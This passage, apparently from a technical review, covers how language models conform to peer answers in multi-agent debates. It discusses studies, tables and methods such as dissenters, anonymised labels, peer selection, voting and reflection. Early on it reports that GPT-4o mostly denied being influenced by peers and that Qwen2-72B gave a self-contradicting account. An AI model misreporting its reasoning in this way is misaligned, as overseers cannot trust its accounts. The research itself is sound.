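The prompt should include anything the developer knows about the peers, because agreement among three independent peers can justify changing an answer when agreement among three copies of one peer does not. For example, it could state that all the peers run on the same model, or that they were right on 40 of the last 50 questions. Unlike general advice to think independently, such facts give the model something to reason with.

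The prompt has failed if harmful switches and corrections both fall, or if the model starts to abandon correct answers that everyone else also gives. Stronger wording is then likely to make the problem worse.

As in Hu and Qu's experiment, the model's own account of its answers is unreliable. When Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers that had changed once the players were present, GPT-4o denied any influence in 241 of 258 cases. Qwen2-72B was asked which of two sentences had its adjectives in the correct order, and it chose the same wrong one as the players. In its explanation, it wrote that the other sentence was better and recommended putting correctness before conformity, but added that it would choose the wrong sentence again because all the other participants had.

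## Changing how the peers' answers reach the model

A developer who controls the prompt can edit the peer block, the part that lists the peers' answers, without changing the instruction. The developer can add a line to the block, shorten it, remove names or leave out some peers. Unlike an instruction, such an edit doesn't depend on the model obeying it.

### An extra dissenter or a shorter list

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed two such changes in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has also learned to follow requests. Four of their six question sets have right answers: MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), PopQA (open-ended factual questions) and an object-counting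 task. The other two, Politiscale and OpinionsQA, ask for opinions.

The factual sets included only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. The model then answered as the last of 2 to 10 participants, after all the others had given the same wrong answer. On all six sets, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B kept fewer of its answers as the group grew. But when the other participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers, its accuracy on MMLU hardly fell at any group size, so the peers' agreement caused the errors, not the dialogue format.

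Zhu and colleagues also found that models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in. For each model, they compared the MMLU questions on which it never yielded, at any group size, with those on which it yielded at least once. When answering alone, the models had given their answers a higher probability on the questions where they never yielded (p < 0.001). PopQA showed a similar pattern when the researchers measured confidence by how consistent a model's repeated answers were. Llama-3-8B also tended to yield more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and yielding across the 57 MMLU subjects.

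This seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's confidence ratings hardly helped to predict which right answers it would abandon. But the probability a model assigns to an option may be a better predictor than a confidence rating it writes out. Zhu and colleagues' result also concerns averages, so it doesn't establish how well one could predict a single switch.

Zhu and colleagues' first method, Devil's Advocate, adds one participant who gives a wrong answer different from the majority's. Their second, Question Distillation, replaces the list of peers' answers with a one-sentence summary. They developed it after examining the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. In their example question, the right answer is C, that neural networks can mix different activation functions, but the peers choose B,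 that only one training method works for them. Llama-3-8B's attention fell heavily on the repeated answer letter. The first and third versions below appear in their paper, and the second is based on their description.

| Version | What the model reads after the question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Six participants, one line each, all choosing B | B (wrong) |
| Devil's Advocate | The same six lines, and one more participant choosing, say, A | Not reported |
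| Question Distillation | One line from the organiser, stating that all earlier participants chose B | C (right) |

On MMLU, both methods made the models more resistant to false majorities, though Zhu and colleagues plot the results without giving exact numbers. Devil's Advocate helped Gemma-2 and Llama-3 most. Mistral and Qwen2 conformed less to begin with and gained less. With Llama-3-8B, Devil's Advocate worked about as well on opinion questions as on factual ones.

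The reported figures come from a separate test with a single user, who asked a trivia question and said he believed a particular wrong answer. To apply Devil's Advocate, the researchers added a second wrong answer to the same sentence, so that "Literalis" became "Literalis or Fidelis". The rate at which the models went along with the user fell from 63.2% to 41.4% for the base Llama-3-8B and from 25.2% to 12.4% for the instruction-tuned one. However, nobody dissents in this version, and the models may have gone along less often because a user who names two possible answers sounds less sure than a user who names one.

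An advantage of Question Distillation is that it removes no information. The model is still told that it is Participant 7 and that everyone before it chose B, so any change in its answer comes from the presentation. It is less clear whether repetition is the cause. An attention map for one question isn't enough to settle this, and the summary also attributes the claim to the organiser instead of the participants. In Hu and Qu's test with two models, one unattributed line reduced the number of right answers more than six did, although with named speakers six lines reduced it more than one. If the peers disagree, the summary has to give the count for each answer, or it will hide the dissent.

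Both experiments used only wrong majorities. Outside an experiment, a developer who adds a devil's advocate doesn't know whether the majority is wrong, and will sometimes add one that contradicts peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo later tested both methods with correct peers as well.

### Does the dissenter have to be right?

Devil's Advocate assumes that breaking the unanimity helps even if the added dissenter is wrong. A wrong dissenter should count for little as evidence. Suppose that a question has four options, and that each peer independently picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The model has chosen C and its peers B. Another peer's vote for A is equally likely (10%) whether the truth is B or C, so it should not affect the model's choice between them, whereas a vote for C is seven times as likely if C is right as if B is. A wrong dissenter is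 informative only indirectly, for instance if the disagreement shows that the question is hard or that the peers are less reliable than the model had assumed.

A dissenter who is wrong can reduce people's conformity, as in Asch's experiments, but less reliably than one who is right. An introductory psychology textbook from Macmillan cites Allen and Levine's 1969 study for the general claim that even a wrong dissenter lowers conformity. According to Zhu and colleagues, Allen and Levine found that dissent reduced conformity on factual questions but had less effect on opinions. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*, a later experiment with female students, compared the two kinds of dissenter directly. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both kinds of item in the study, while one who was even further off than the majority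 reduced it significantly only on visual items.

With language models, even a right voice is not dependable. Soffer and colleagues replaced up to five of their seven wrong peers with allies who gave the right answer, with no group labels on anyone. The first ally left average yielding about where it was (13.3% without, 14.1% with), because the models split by size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters yielded slightly less, while five of the eight smaller ones yielded more. Qwen2.5-7B rose by 9.6 points. These are the average rates of yielding as the number of right peers grew:

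| Right peers out of seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion and more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer when the right one approached a majority, as if they were counting votes. For the larger models, each additional peer who gave the right answer helped.

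Other studies that Soffer and colleagues review also have conflicting results. Bellina and colleagues found that a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while Liu and colleagues found that one correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. Oddly, a wrong dissenter helped Zhu and colleagues' small models, while a right one had no effect on several models of similar size. However, Zhu and colleagues added their dissenter to a full majority, whereas Soffer and colleagues replaced one of its members. Neither experiment tested a right and a wrong dissenter against the same majority, so we can't tell whether the dissenter's answer matters. For now, the evidence for Devil's Advocate consists of a result for a few small models and an analogy with people that holds only in part.

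### Names, groups and credentials

A peer block often contains details besides the answers, such as the peers' names, the models they run on or their rank. A developer can delete all of these. Soffer and colleagues tested group labels that were meaningless colours, as well as labels with real meaning. They truthfully told the model that it was an AI, or which model family it belonged to, and labelled the peers as members of the same group or a different one. In a further test, they labelled the peers as having or lacking a safety credential, such as an audit against a safety policy.

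| Label on the seven wrong peers | Yielding |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Same family of models | 16.4% |
| GPT models, a different family | 6.9% |
| Safety credential | 19.6% |
| No safety credential | 6.2% |

The differences between no label and the human and same-family labels could be due to chance. The safety-audit credential increased yielding more than anything else in the table, even though a safety audit has no bearing on whether someone is right about a chemistry question. When the model had the credential itself, it yielded to peers who shared it 23.5% of the time. This rose to 35.8% when one peer without the credential gave the right answer, so the correction increased conformity instead of reducing it.

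Deleting the labels should move every row to about 13.3%. This would improve some rows but almost double yielding to GPT models. Keeping the GPT label would therefore help the model resist false majorities, but it would probably also make the model discount those peers when they were right. Soffer and colleagues didn't test correct majorities, so the size of that loss is unknown. They also note that a block without labels may not be neutral, since models may assume that unnamed participants in a study are human.

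Whether to remove a peer's rank is harder to judge, because a real expert's answer deserves more weight. Qu and colleagues tested authority labels, and Hu and Qu's expert panel reduced the models' right answers more than any other named source did. But a model can't check a title it reads in a prompt. Soffer and colleagues make the same point about credentials and recommend verifying them outside the model, through authenticated communication between agents. A developer who has verified a title has a reason to leave it in the prompt.

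The peers' tone also affects how much a model conforms. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when peers spoke in ordinary sentences ("I think it is Kings") than when they gave bare answers, and even more when the peers sounded certain. Hesitant wording reduced conformity in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2. Showing the model only bare answers avoids these effects of tone, but it also removes any honest doubt that a peer expressed.

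### Hiding which answer is the model's own

In a multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and then a vote decides the result. Each model usually also sees its own last answer, labelled as its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed that label and the peers' labels, so a model reads two answers with no label showing which one it gave.

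The experiments measured the effect in groups of five copies of the same model, where each copy reads one other copy's answer. "Conformity" is the share of disagreements in which a copy adopts its peer's answer, and "obstinacy" is the share in which it repeats its own. Both measures count right and wrong answers alike, so neither matches resistance or receptivity.

To explain the gap between the two, Choi and colleagues treat the agent's beliefs as a set of weights $\alpha$, one for each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to its weight, by $w_{\text{own}}$ if the agent gave it and $w_{\text{peer}}$ if the peer did. The agent then picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight $T$. This gives

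$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{T}$$

The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is the bias due to identity. Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 5 and its peer's a weight of 3, then adds 1 to its own and 4 to the peer's because of who gave each answer. The peer's answer leads 7 to 6, even though the agent believed its own answer more. Without identity labels, the agent would have to split the same 5 points evenly, and its own answer would lead 7.5 to 5.5.

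In most of the combinations of model and question set that Choi and colleagues tried, conformity exceeded obstinacy. Exceptions included Mistral-7B on school mathematics problems, where the agents tended to keep their own answers. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, removing the labels cut the gap between conformity and obstinacy from 0.608 to 0.024. If the agent always ended on either its own answer or its peer's, it chose its peer's about 80% of the time with labels and about 51% without them.

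An even split is fair when both answers come from copies of the same model, since neither copy is more likely to be right. But it is also nearly guaranteed, because an agent that can't tell which answer is its own can't favour either by origin. An agent that tossed a coin would show no gap either. The closed gap therefore confirms that the bias is gone, but it doesn't show that the agent now picks the better answer, and any gain in resistance may have reduced receptivity.

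Anonymity also doesn't hide how many peers chose each answer, so an agent that reads six votes for B and one for C can still see the majority. In groups of different models, an agent may still recognise its own writing. Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that chat models, unlike base models, distinguish their own text from that of other models.

### Choosing which peers an agent reads

The most drastic change to the peer block is to leave some peers out. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when Estornell and Liu presented debate-pruning methods at NeurIPS. Choi and colleagues cite them among several groups reporting that debates often go better when each agent reads only a few others' answers. Later systems chose which peers to include by their stated confidence or by how predictable their text was to the model. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, object that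 models are often confident when wrong, and that predictable text is fluent but not necessarily correct.

Their own system, DEAR, looks at how similar the agents' replies are. After each round, every agent sums up its reasoning in a conclusion. A separate program converts the conclusions and the reasoning into vectors and gives each pair of agents a similarity score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, averaged over the two. With $V$ agents, DEAR then computes how strongly agent $i$ leans towards agent $j$, and how uncertain it is overall:

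$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}$$

In a group of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the others has leanings of 0.20 and 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.67. A small network takes these numbers for the whole group and decides, for every pair, whether one agent will read the other in the next round. A second network sets how random each agent's writing will be. Reinforcement learning trains both networks by rewarding correct final answers, while the language models stay unchanged. The networks therefore learn which patterns of agreement tend to lead to correct answers, instead of following a fixed rule such as "ignore the majority". The first network also receives each agent's identity, so it may learn that some agents are more reliable.

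In a GPQA example from Wu and colleagues, the agents had to infer the number of loops in a physics diagram from a factor of $1/(4\pi)^6$. One agent correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. DEAR showed the first agent no other responses in the next round, whereas an ordinary debate would have shown it two confident arguments for six. The agent again worked out that each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$. The other two read everyone's responses, and one corrected itself in that round and the other in the next.

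Wu and colleagues measured how often a Qwen3-8B agent outside the majority made a harmful or beneficial switch to the majority's answer. Some systems, such as CortexDebate, select peers by confidence.

| Question set | Ordinary debate: harmful / beneficial | CortexDebate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.3% / 65.2% | 19.2% / 69.7% | 12.5% / 84.2% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 51.4% / 73.9% | 23.3% / 59.6% | 18.3% / 82.5% |
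| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% / 74.5% | 16.7% / 83.3% | 14.2% / 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.7% / 79.3% | 20.8% / 68.3% | 18.3% / 86.7% |

CortexDebate reduced harmful switches on all four sets, but it also reduced beneficial ones on two of them. DEAR improved both rates on every set, unlike the BenchForm persona and Hao and colleagues' warning. It raised average accuracy from 65.3% in ordinary debate to 72.3% on four sets of mathematics problems, and from 65.5% to 73.7% on four sets of other questions, while using about a third as much text. On the other questions, ordinary debate did worse than a vote without discussion (68.2%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, gained 13 points on mathematics and 7 on the other questions.

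The switching rates are hard to compare because each method produces its own debates, so the agents in the minority faced different questions and arguments under each one. The rates may also rest on few cases, since each set had at most 400 questions and the agents got over 90% of the GSM8K ones right. DEAR also changes both which peers' answers the agents read and how random their writing is, so peer selection may not explain all of the difference in switching. Wu and colleagues did switch off each network separately, and accuracy fell most without peer selection, but they don't report the effect on either kind of switch.

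It is also unclear how similarity scores could distinguish a lone agent that is right from one that is wrong, which Hao and colleagues' head counts failed to do. The scores cover the reasoning as well as the answer, so the network may have learned to distinguish agents that reach the same answer by different reasoning from agents that repeat the same argument. The agents also read full arguments, and a wrong agent can learn more from an argument than from an answer letter alone.

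Having agents read fewer peers is not enough on its own. In a comparison with six agents built on three different models, debates with fixed reading patterns averaged 58.0% for a star and 52.7% for a ring, against 70.0% for DEAR. DEAR's training also carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. With GPT-4o-mini, networks trained on mathematics scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on science questions and 72.0% for ordinary debate. A developer would therefore need a set of questions with known answers, preferably of the kind the agents will face.

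## Having the model answer before it sees the peers

In some of their conditions, Deutsch and Gerard had students write down their own judgement of the lines before seeing anyone else's. Some used a Magic Pad, which wipes clean when one lifts its plastic cover. They erased their note after each round, knowing that nobody else would ever read it. Others wrote on a sheet of paper that they did not sign and later threw away. A further group signed their sheets and handed them to the experimenter. These are the average numbers of errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24:

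| What the student wrote first | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Note on a Magic Pad, erased each round | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing an answer on paper first cut errors by 64% to 77%, and writing it on a Magic Pad cut them by 34%. Deutsch and Gerard think people feel pressure to be consistent with themselves as well as with the group, and feel it more when someone else might hold them to their word. They suspect that students with unsigned sheets still felt observed because the writing stayed on the page. A reminder alone can't explain the difference between paper and pad, since both groups could look at their note while they answered. However, each group had only 11 to 13 students. The errors also come only from rounds with a wrong majority, so the experiment doesn't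 show whether writing an answer down made students slower to accept a correction.

### Visible, hidden and final answers

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless a program puts the earlier text back into the prompt. "The model answers first" can therefore mean three different things:

- **Visible:** the model answers again with its first answer in the prompt, labelled as its own, along with the peers' answers.
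- **Hidden:** the program stores the first answer, and the model answers again with only the peers' answers in the prompt.
- **Final:** the first answer stands, and a program combines all the agents' answers by vote.

Letting the model answer first resembles the students' sheets of paper only if the model can see that answer when it responds again. A hidden first answer can't influence the next one, so it is just a measurement. Hussain and Nielbo used first answers only in this way, so their resistance rates describe models that had not committed to an answer. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its previous answer, as most multi-agent debates do, so their switching rates are not directly comparable with Hussain and Nielbo's rates.

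### What a visible answer changes

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) directly compared showing a model its first answer with hiding it. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. The researchers then told Gemma about an invented adviser model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's choice matched Gemma's, differed from it, or was withheld. In the hidden condition, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx".

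On average, Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. When the advice was withheld, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages.

Three further tests help explain the effect. In the first, Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it wasn't just copying whatever answer was in the prompt. In the second, the prompt listed the latitudes of invented cities, so Gemma didn't need to recall anything, and the effect was about as large as before. In the third, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, and the effect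 disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Showing a model that an answer is its own therefore makes it more likely to keep that answer, whether right or wrong. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. However, Gemma was more likely to keep answers that it had been confident in from the start, and on the very easy task it corrected all but about a quarter of the planted errors.

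This also means that having the model answer first conflicts with a method from the previous section. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues removed the labels that show an agent which answer is its own. Without those labels, seeing its first answer should no longer make the agent more likely to keep it.

### When steadiness helps

Without its first answer in view, Gemma gave in too easily. On a question with two options, a model should keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's confidence had to be much higher than that before it kept a hidden answer more often than not:

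| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence that should be enough | Confidence that Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner given the same information. After opposite advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Showing the answer brought Gemma closer to the ideal, but only because its bias toward a visible answer offset its overreaction to the advice. With no advice, Gemma was overconfident by 0.21 when its answer was visible.

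Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right when it and its peers disagree. Suppose that keeping the first answer visible cuts switching from 85% to 39%, whether that answer is right or wrong. Take 100 two-option questions on which the model and an adviser disagree. If the model is right at first on 60 of them, it ends with 43 right answers when its first answer is hidden and 52 when it is visible. If it is right at first on only 30, it ends with 64 when the answer is hidden and 46 when it is visible. On these assumptions, keeping the first answer visible raises accuracy only if the model is right in more than half of its disagreements. In the earlier example, three 70% accurate peers contradict a 90% accurate model. If the peers are independent, the model is right in only 41% of such cases, so keeping its answer visible would lower accuracy. If they are copies of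 one another, the model is right in 79%, so it would raise accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but always with one adviser. None of these studies isolates the effect of commitment under a false majority. To do that, a study would need to give the model a fixed set of unanimous wrong peers, show it its own first answer in one condition and hide it in the other, then repeat the comparison with peers who are right. For now, the case for showing a model its first answer rests on an experiment with a single adviser and an analogy with a few dozen students.

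### Answering together or in turn

In a group of agents, the order of answering determines whether each one commits to an answer before reading the others'. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared two formats using 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that everyone was. In the simultaneous format, both models gave a verdict before seeing the other's, then had up to three more rounds to reach agreement. In the sequential format, the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own.

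GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in the simultaneous format. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially disagreed on 33.9% of the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 3.1% of all dilemmas and Claude on 28.2%. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 6 of 1,000 debates, and Gemini in 412. But when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they answered independently.

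Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own verdict, from conformity, the tendency to give a verdict that others have given. The statistical model also accounts for each language model's general leanings and for the dilemma. Its estimates are odds ratios, so a value of 2 means the odds of a verdict double and a value of 1 means they stay the same.

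| | Own verdict in the last round | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Whether GPT-4.1 conforms to another model can depend on whether it answers first. On dilemmas where it would otherwise choose evenly between two verdicts, GPT-4.1 agrees with the other model about 90% of the time if it sees that model's verdict before answering. If it gives its own verdict first and then reads the opposite one, it repeats its own more than 85% of the time.

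When Claude answered after GPT-4.1, however, the two agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time, well below their rate when answering independently. That looks more like contrarian behaviour than conformity, although Claude's fitted estimate (1.03) implies that it barely responded to verdicts from the same round. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, had high inertia and tended to avoid verdicts that others had just given. So collecting first answers simultaneously won't affect every model in the same way.

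Moral dilemmas like these have no answer key, so the study measures changes in the models' answers and can't show whether GPT-4.1 was right to hold its position or wrong to join Claude. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also describe their three main models as outdated.

### When to vote instead

If the agents' first answers are final, no agent can conform, because none reads the others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much accuracy this gives up. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven sets, and a program took the most common answer, either straight away or after rounds of debate in which each copy read all the others. The figures are average accuracy in percent:

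| Model | One copy alone | Immediate vote | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

For Qwen, mathematics accounts for the whole gap between the immediate vote and two rounds of debate. On simple arithmetic, the immediate vote scored 99% and the vote after debate scored 76%. On the five sets without calculation, the two methods scored within three points, and debate was sometimes ahead. Llama did better with the immediate vote on five of the seven sets.

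Choi and colleagues explain the result with belief weights like those in *When Identity Skews Debate*, but here every answer that an agent reads simply adds 1 to that answer's weight. Let $a$ be the weight on the right answer and $A$ the total weight, so that the agent answers correctly with probability $p = a/A$. It now reads $n$ answers, including its own. If these are also right with an average probability of $p$, it expects to read $np$ right ones, and its expected new probability is

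$$\frac{a + np}{A + n} = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

A single debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agent stays where it was. Such a process is called a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

The proof assumes that agents weigh every answer equally, whether it is right or wrong and however good the argument for it. An agent that can recognise a better argument violates this assumption, so the theorem describes debates in which agents in effect go by how many peers give each answer. It doesn't show that discussion can never help.

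Discussion can make the vote less accurate even when the average agent gets no worse, because voting helps when agents make different errors, and discussion tends to make their errors the same. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions reach a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

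Choi and colleagues also tried locking answers during the debate. When they used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, which shows how much locking could help if the right answers were known. Without the key, they had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the immediate vote.

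Voting doesn't protect against a false majority that exists before the agents share their answers. If four of five agents start with the same mistake, the vote returns that mistake, and an agent with a good argument against it has no chance to present it. When the most common answer is wrong, adding more agents makes the vote more likely to return it.

Voting immediately usually makes sense when the agents are copies of one model and their answers are short and easy to tally. Discussion makes more sense when agents have different information or can check one another's arguments. Choi and colleagues saw a hint of this when they gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, but on school mathematics voting still scored 13 points higher. Wu and colleagues' system, DEAR, also beat voting, but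 only after training.

### A procedure and its signs of failure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Send the question to every agent separately, with room to write out its reasoning, and collect all the answers before showing any of them.
2. If the agents are copies of one model and their answers can be counted, take the vote and stop.
3. Otherwise, send each agent the question again with its own answer and reasoning, labelled as its own, followed by the peers' answers. Tell it that it may keep its answer or change it.
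4. On test questions with known answers, measure resistance and receptivity with the agent's own answer visible, as in step 3, and again with it hidden.

Room to reason in step 1 matters because the agent's first answer will be harder to change later. Hussain and Nielbo also recommend that an agent derive its answer before it sees its peers' answers, where the task allows it. However, their reasoning prompt showed the peers' answers first, so they did not test this recommendation.

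Step 4 shows whether committing to an answer does more than make the agent stubborn. If receptivity falls about as much as resistance rises, seeing its first answer is making the agent keep its mistakes as well as its correct answers, which will lower accuracy wherever the peers are usually right. If the first answers themselves become less accurate, the problem is probably in step 1, often because the output format requires an answer before any reasoning.

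The developer should also compare the final answers with a simple vote on the stored first answers. If the vote is more accurate, the exchange is making the answers worse and the developer should drop it. Growing agreement between the agents is no reason to keep it, because agents that just copy one another also agree more with each round.

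## Asking the model to reason or reflect once it has seen the peers

After seeing the peers' answers, a model can still reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought) or re-examine an answer it has just given (reflection). In the ice cube example, chain of thought would have Qwen explain which way heat flows before it chose an option, with the three wrong answers already in the prompt. Reflection would come after Qwen had switched to the peers' answer. Either method might make the model check the question itself, which a warning about majorities mostly fails to do.

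### A second look in BenchForm

Weng and colleagues tested reflection on the five large models that they had given the independent persona. Each model first answered after seeing the six players' answers. In a second message, the researchers told it to re-evaluate that answer from its own knowledge, to agree with others only if their reasoning fitted sound evidence, and to put its independent judgement first. It had to give its final answer in a fixed format with no other details.

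Under Trust the players are wrong after five correct rounds, and under Doubt they are right after five wrong ones. These are the changes with reflection, in percent:

| Model | Right answers lost under Trust | Right answers lost under Doubt | Independence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.9 → 11.0 | 26.6 → 11.6 | 55.4 → 84.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 32.8 → 18.2 | 40.4 → 16.2 | 51.0 → 73.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 44.4 → 22.8 | 69.9 → 35.2 | 28.6 → 68.5 |
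| Qwen2-72B | 30.5 → 45.0 | Fell from 30.0 | Little change from 57.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | Rose from 15.3 | Fell from 43.2 | Rose from 56.1 |

The last figure for Llama3-70B can't be right as printed. The independence rate counts only questions answered correctly under both Trust and Doubt, and the model still loses 35.2% of its right answers under Doubt, so the rate can be at most 64.8%. That would still be a large improvement. For GPT-4o, reflection raised the rate about ten points more than the persona did.

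Reflection also made GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2-72B accept fewer corrections when the players were right from the start, which the independence rate doesn't measure. Llama3.1-405B instead followed the players more often, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2-72B gave up more right answers under Trust because, according to Weng and colleagues, it tended to drop its answer on reflection and side with the majority. This may not be a failure of reasoning, since the players had just been right five times in a row.

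The experiment can't show whether the second look itself helped, because the message also told the model to favour its own judgement and so worked partly as another instruction to be independent. The required format also left the model little room to write out a check, as with the persona.

### Both prompts, with right and wrong peers

Qu and colleagues tested chain of thought and reflection with more neutral wording. They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering logic puzzles, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then saw one-line answers from six named peers and answered again. Its first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model had visibly committed to it.

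Without either prompt, replacing the mixed panel with six wrong peers raised harmful revision (right to wrong) from 15.6% to 62.9%. Replacing it with six right peers raised beneficial revision (wrong to right) from 32.7% to 51.5%. The averages hide very different models:

| Model | Harmful revision: mixed → all wrong | Beneficial revision: mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
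| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qwen adopted nearly any answer that six peers agreed on, while Gemma hardly changed its answers. Contrary to the title, Mistral's beneficial revisions rose by more than its harmful ones.

Qu and colleagues suggest that the overall gap arises partly from the harder questions and partly because the peers gave no reasons for their answers. They cite research showing that people often keep a false belief when a correction comes without an explanation. The mixed panel probably also adds to the gap. The right answer already leads there by three votes to one, so replacing that panel with six wrong peers is a bigger change than replacing it with six right ones.

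When the six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong also changed to match it. This matters for any system that votes afterwards, because mistakes that would have been scattered across several options end up on one.

Job titles had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one peer in the mixed panel a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. When the titled peers all gave one answer and the untitled peers another, increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made models switch to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

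For chain of thought, Qu and colleagues asked the model to think step by step and briefly explain its reasoning, both when it answered alone and after it saw the peers' responses. The second time, they also told it to consider whether those responses changed its answer. For reflection, they used the ordinary prompts, then added a third message asking the model to consider whether the peers should influence its decision and whether the question supported its current answer. They told the model it could keep or change that answer.

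| | Harmful revision with six wrong peers | Beneficial revision with six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Chain of thought | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Chain of thought raised resistance from 36.1% to 63.5%, and reflection raised it to 58.8%. Both lowered receptivity by about 20 points. The starting rates are slightly higher than those given earlier because these figures include panels with a job title.

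Whether these prompts help depends on how often the model is right when the group contradicts it. Suppose that either the model or its unanimous peers are right. Chain of thought then saves 27.4 of every 100 right answers and loses 20.2 of every 100 corrections, so it raises accuracy if the model is right in more than about 42% of such disagreements. For reflection, the threshold is about 46%. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate model and three 70% accurate peers, the model is right in 79% of these disagreements if the peers are copies of one another. At Qu and colleagues' rates, chain of thought would then add about 17 right answers per 100 disagreements and reflection about 14. If the peers are independent, the model is right in 41% of the disagreements, and both prompts would slightly lower accuracy.

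### Why both prompts preserve mistakes

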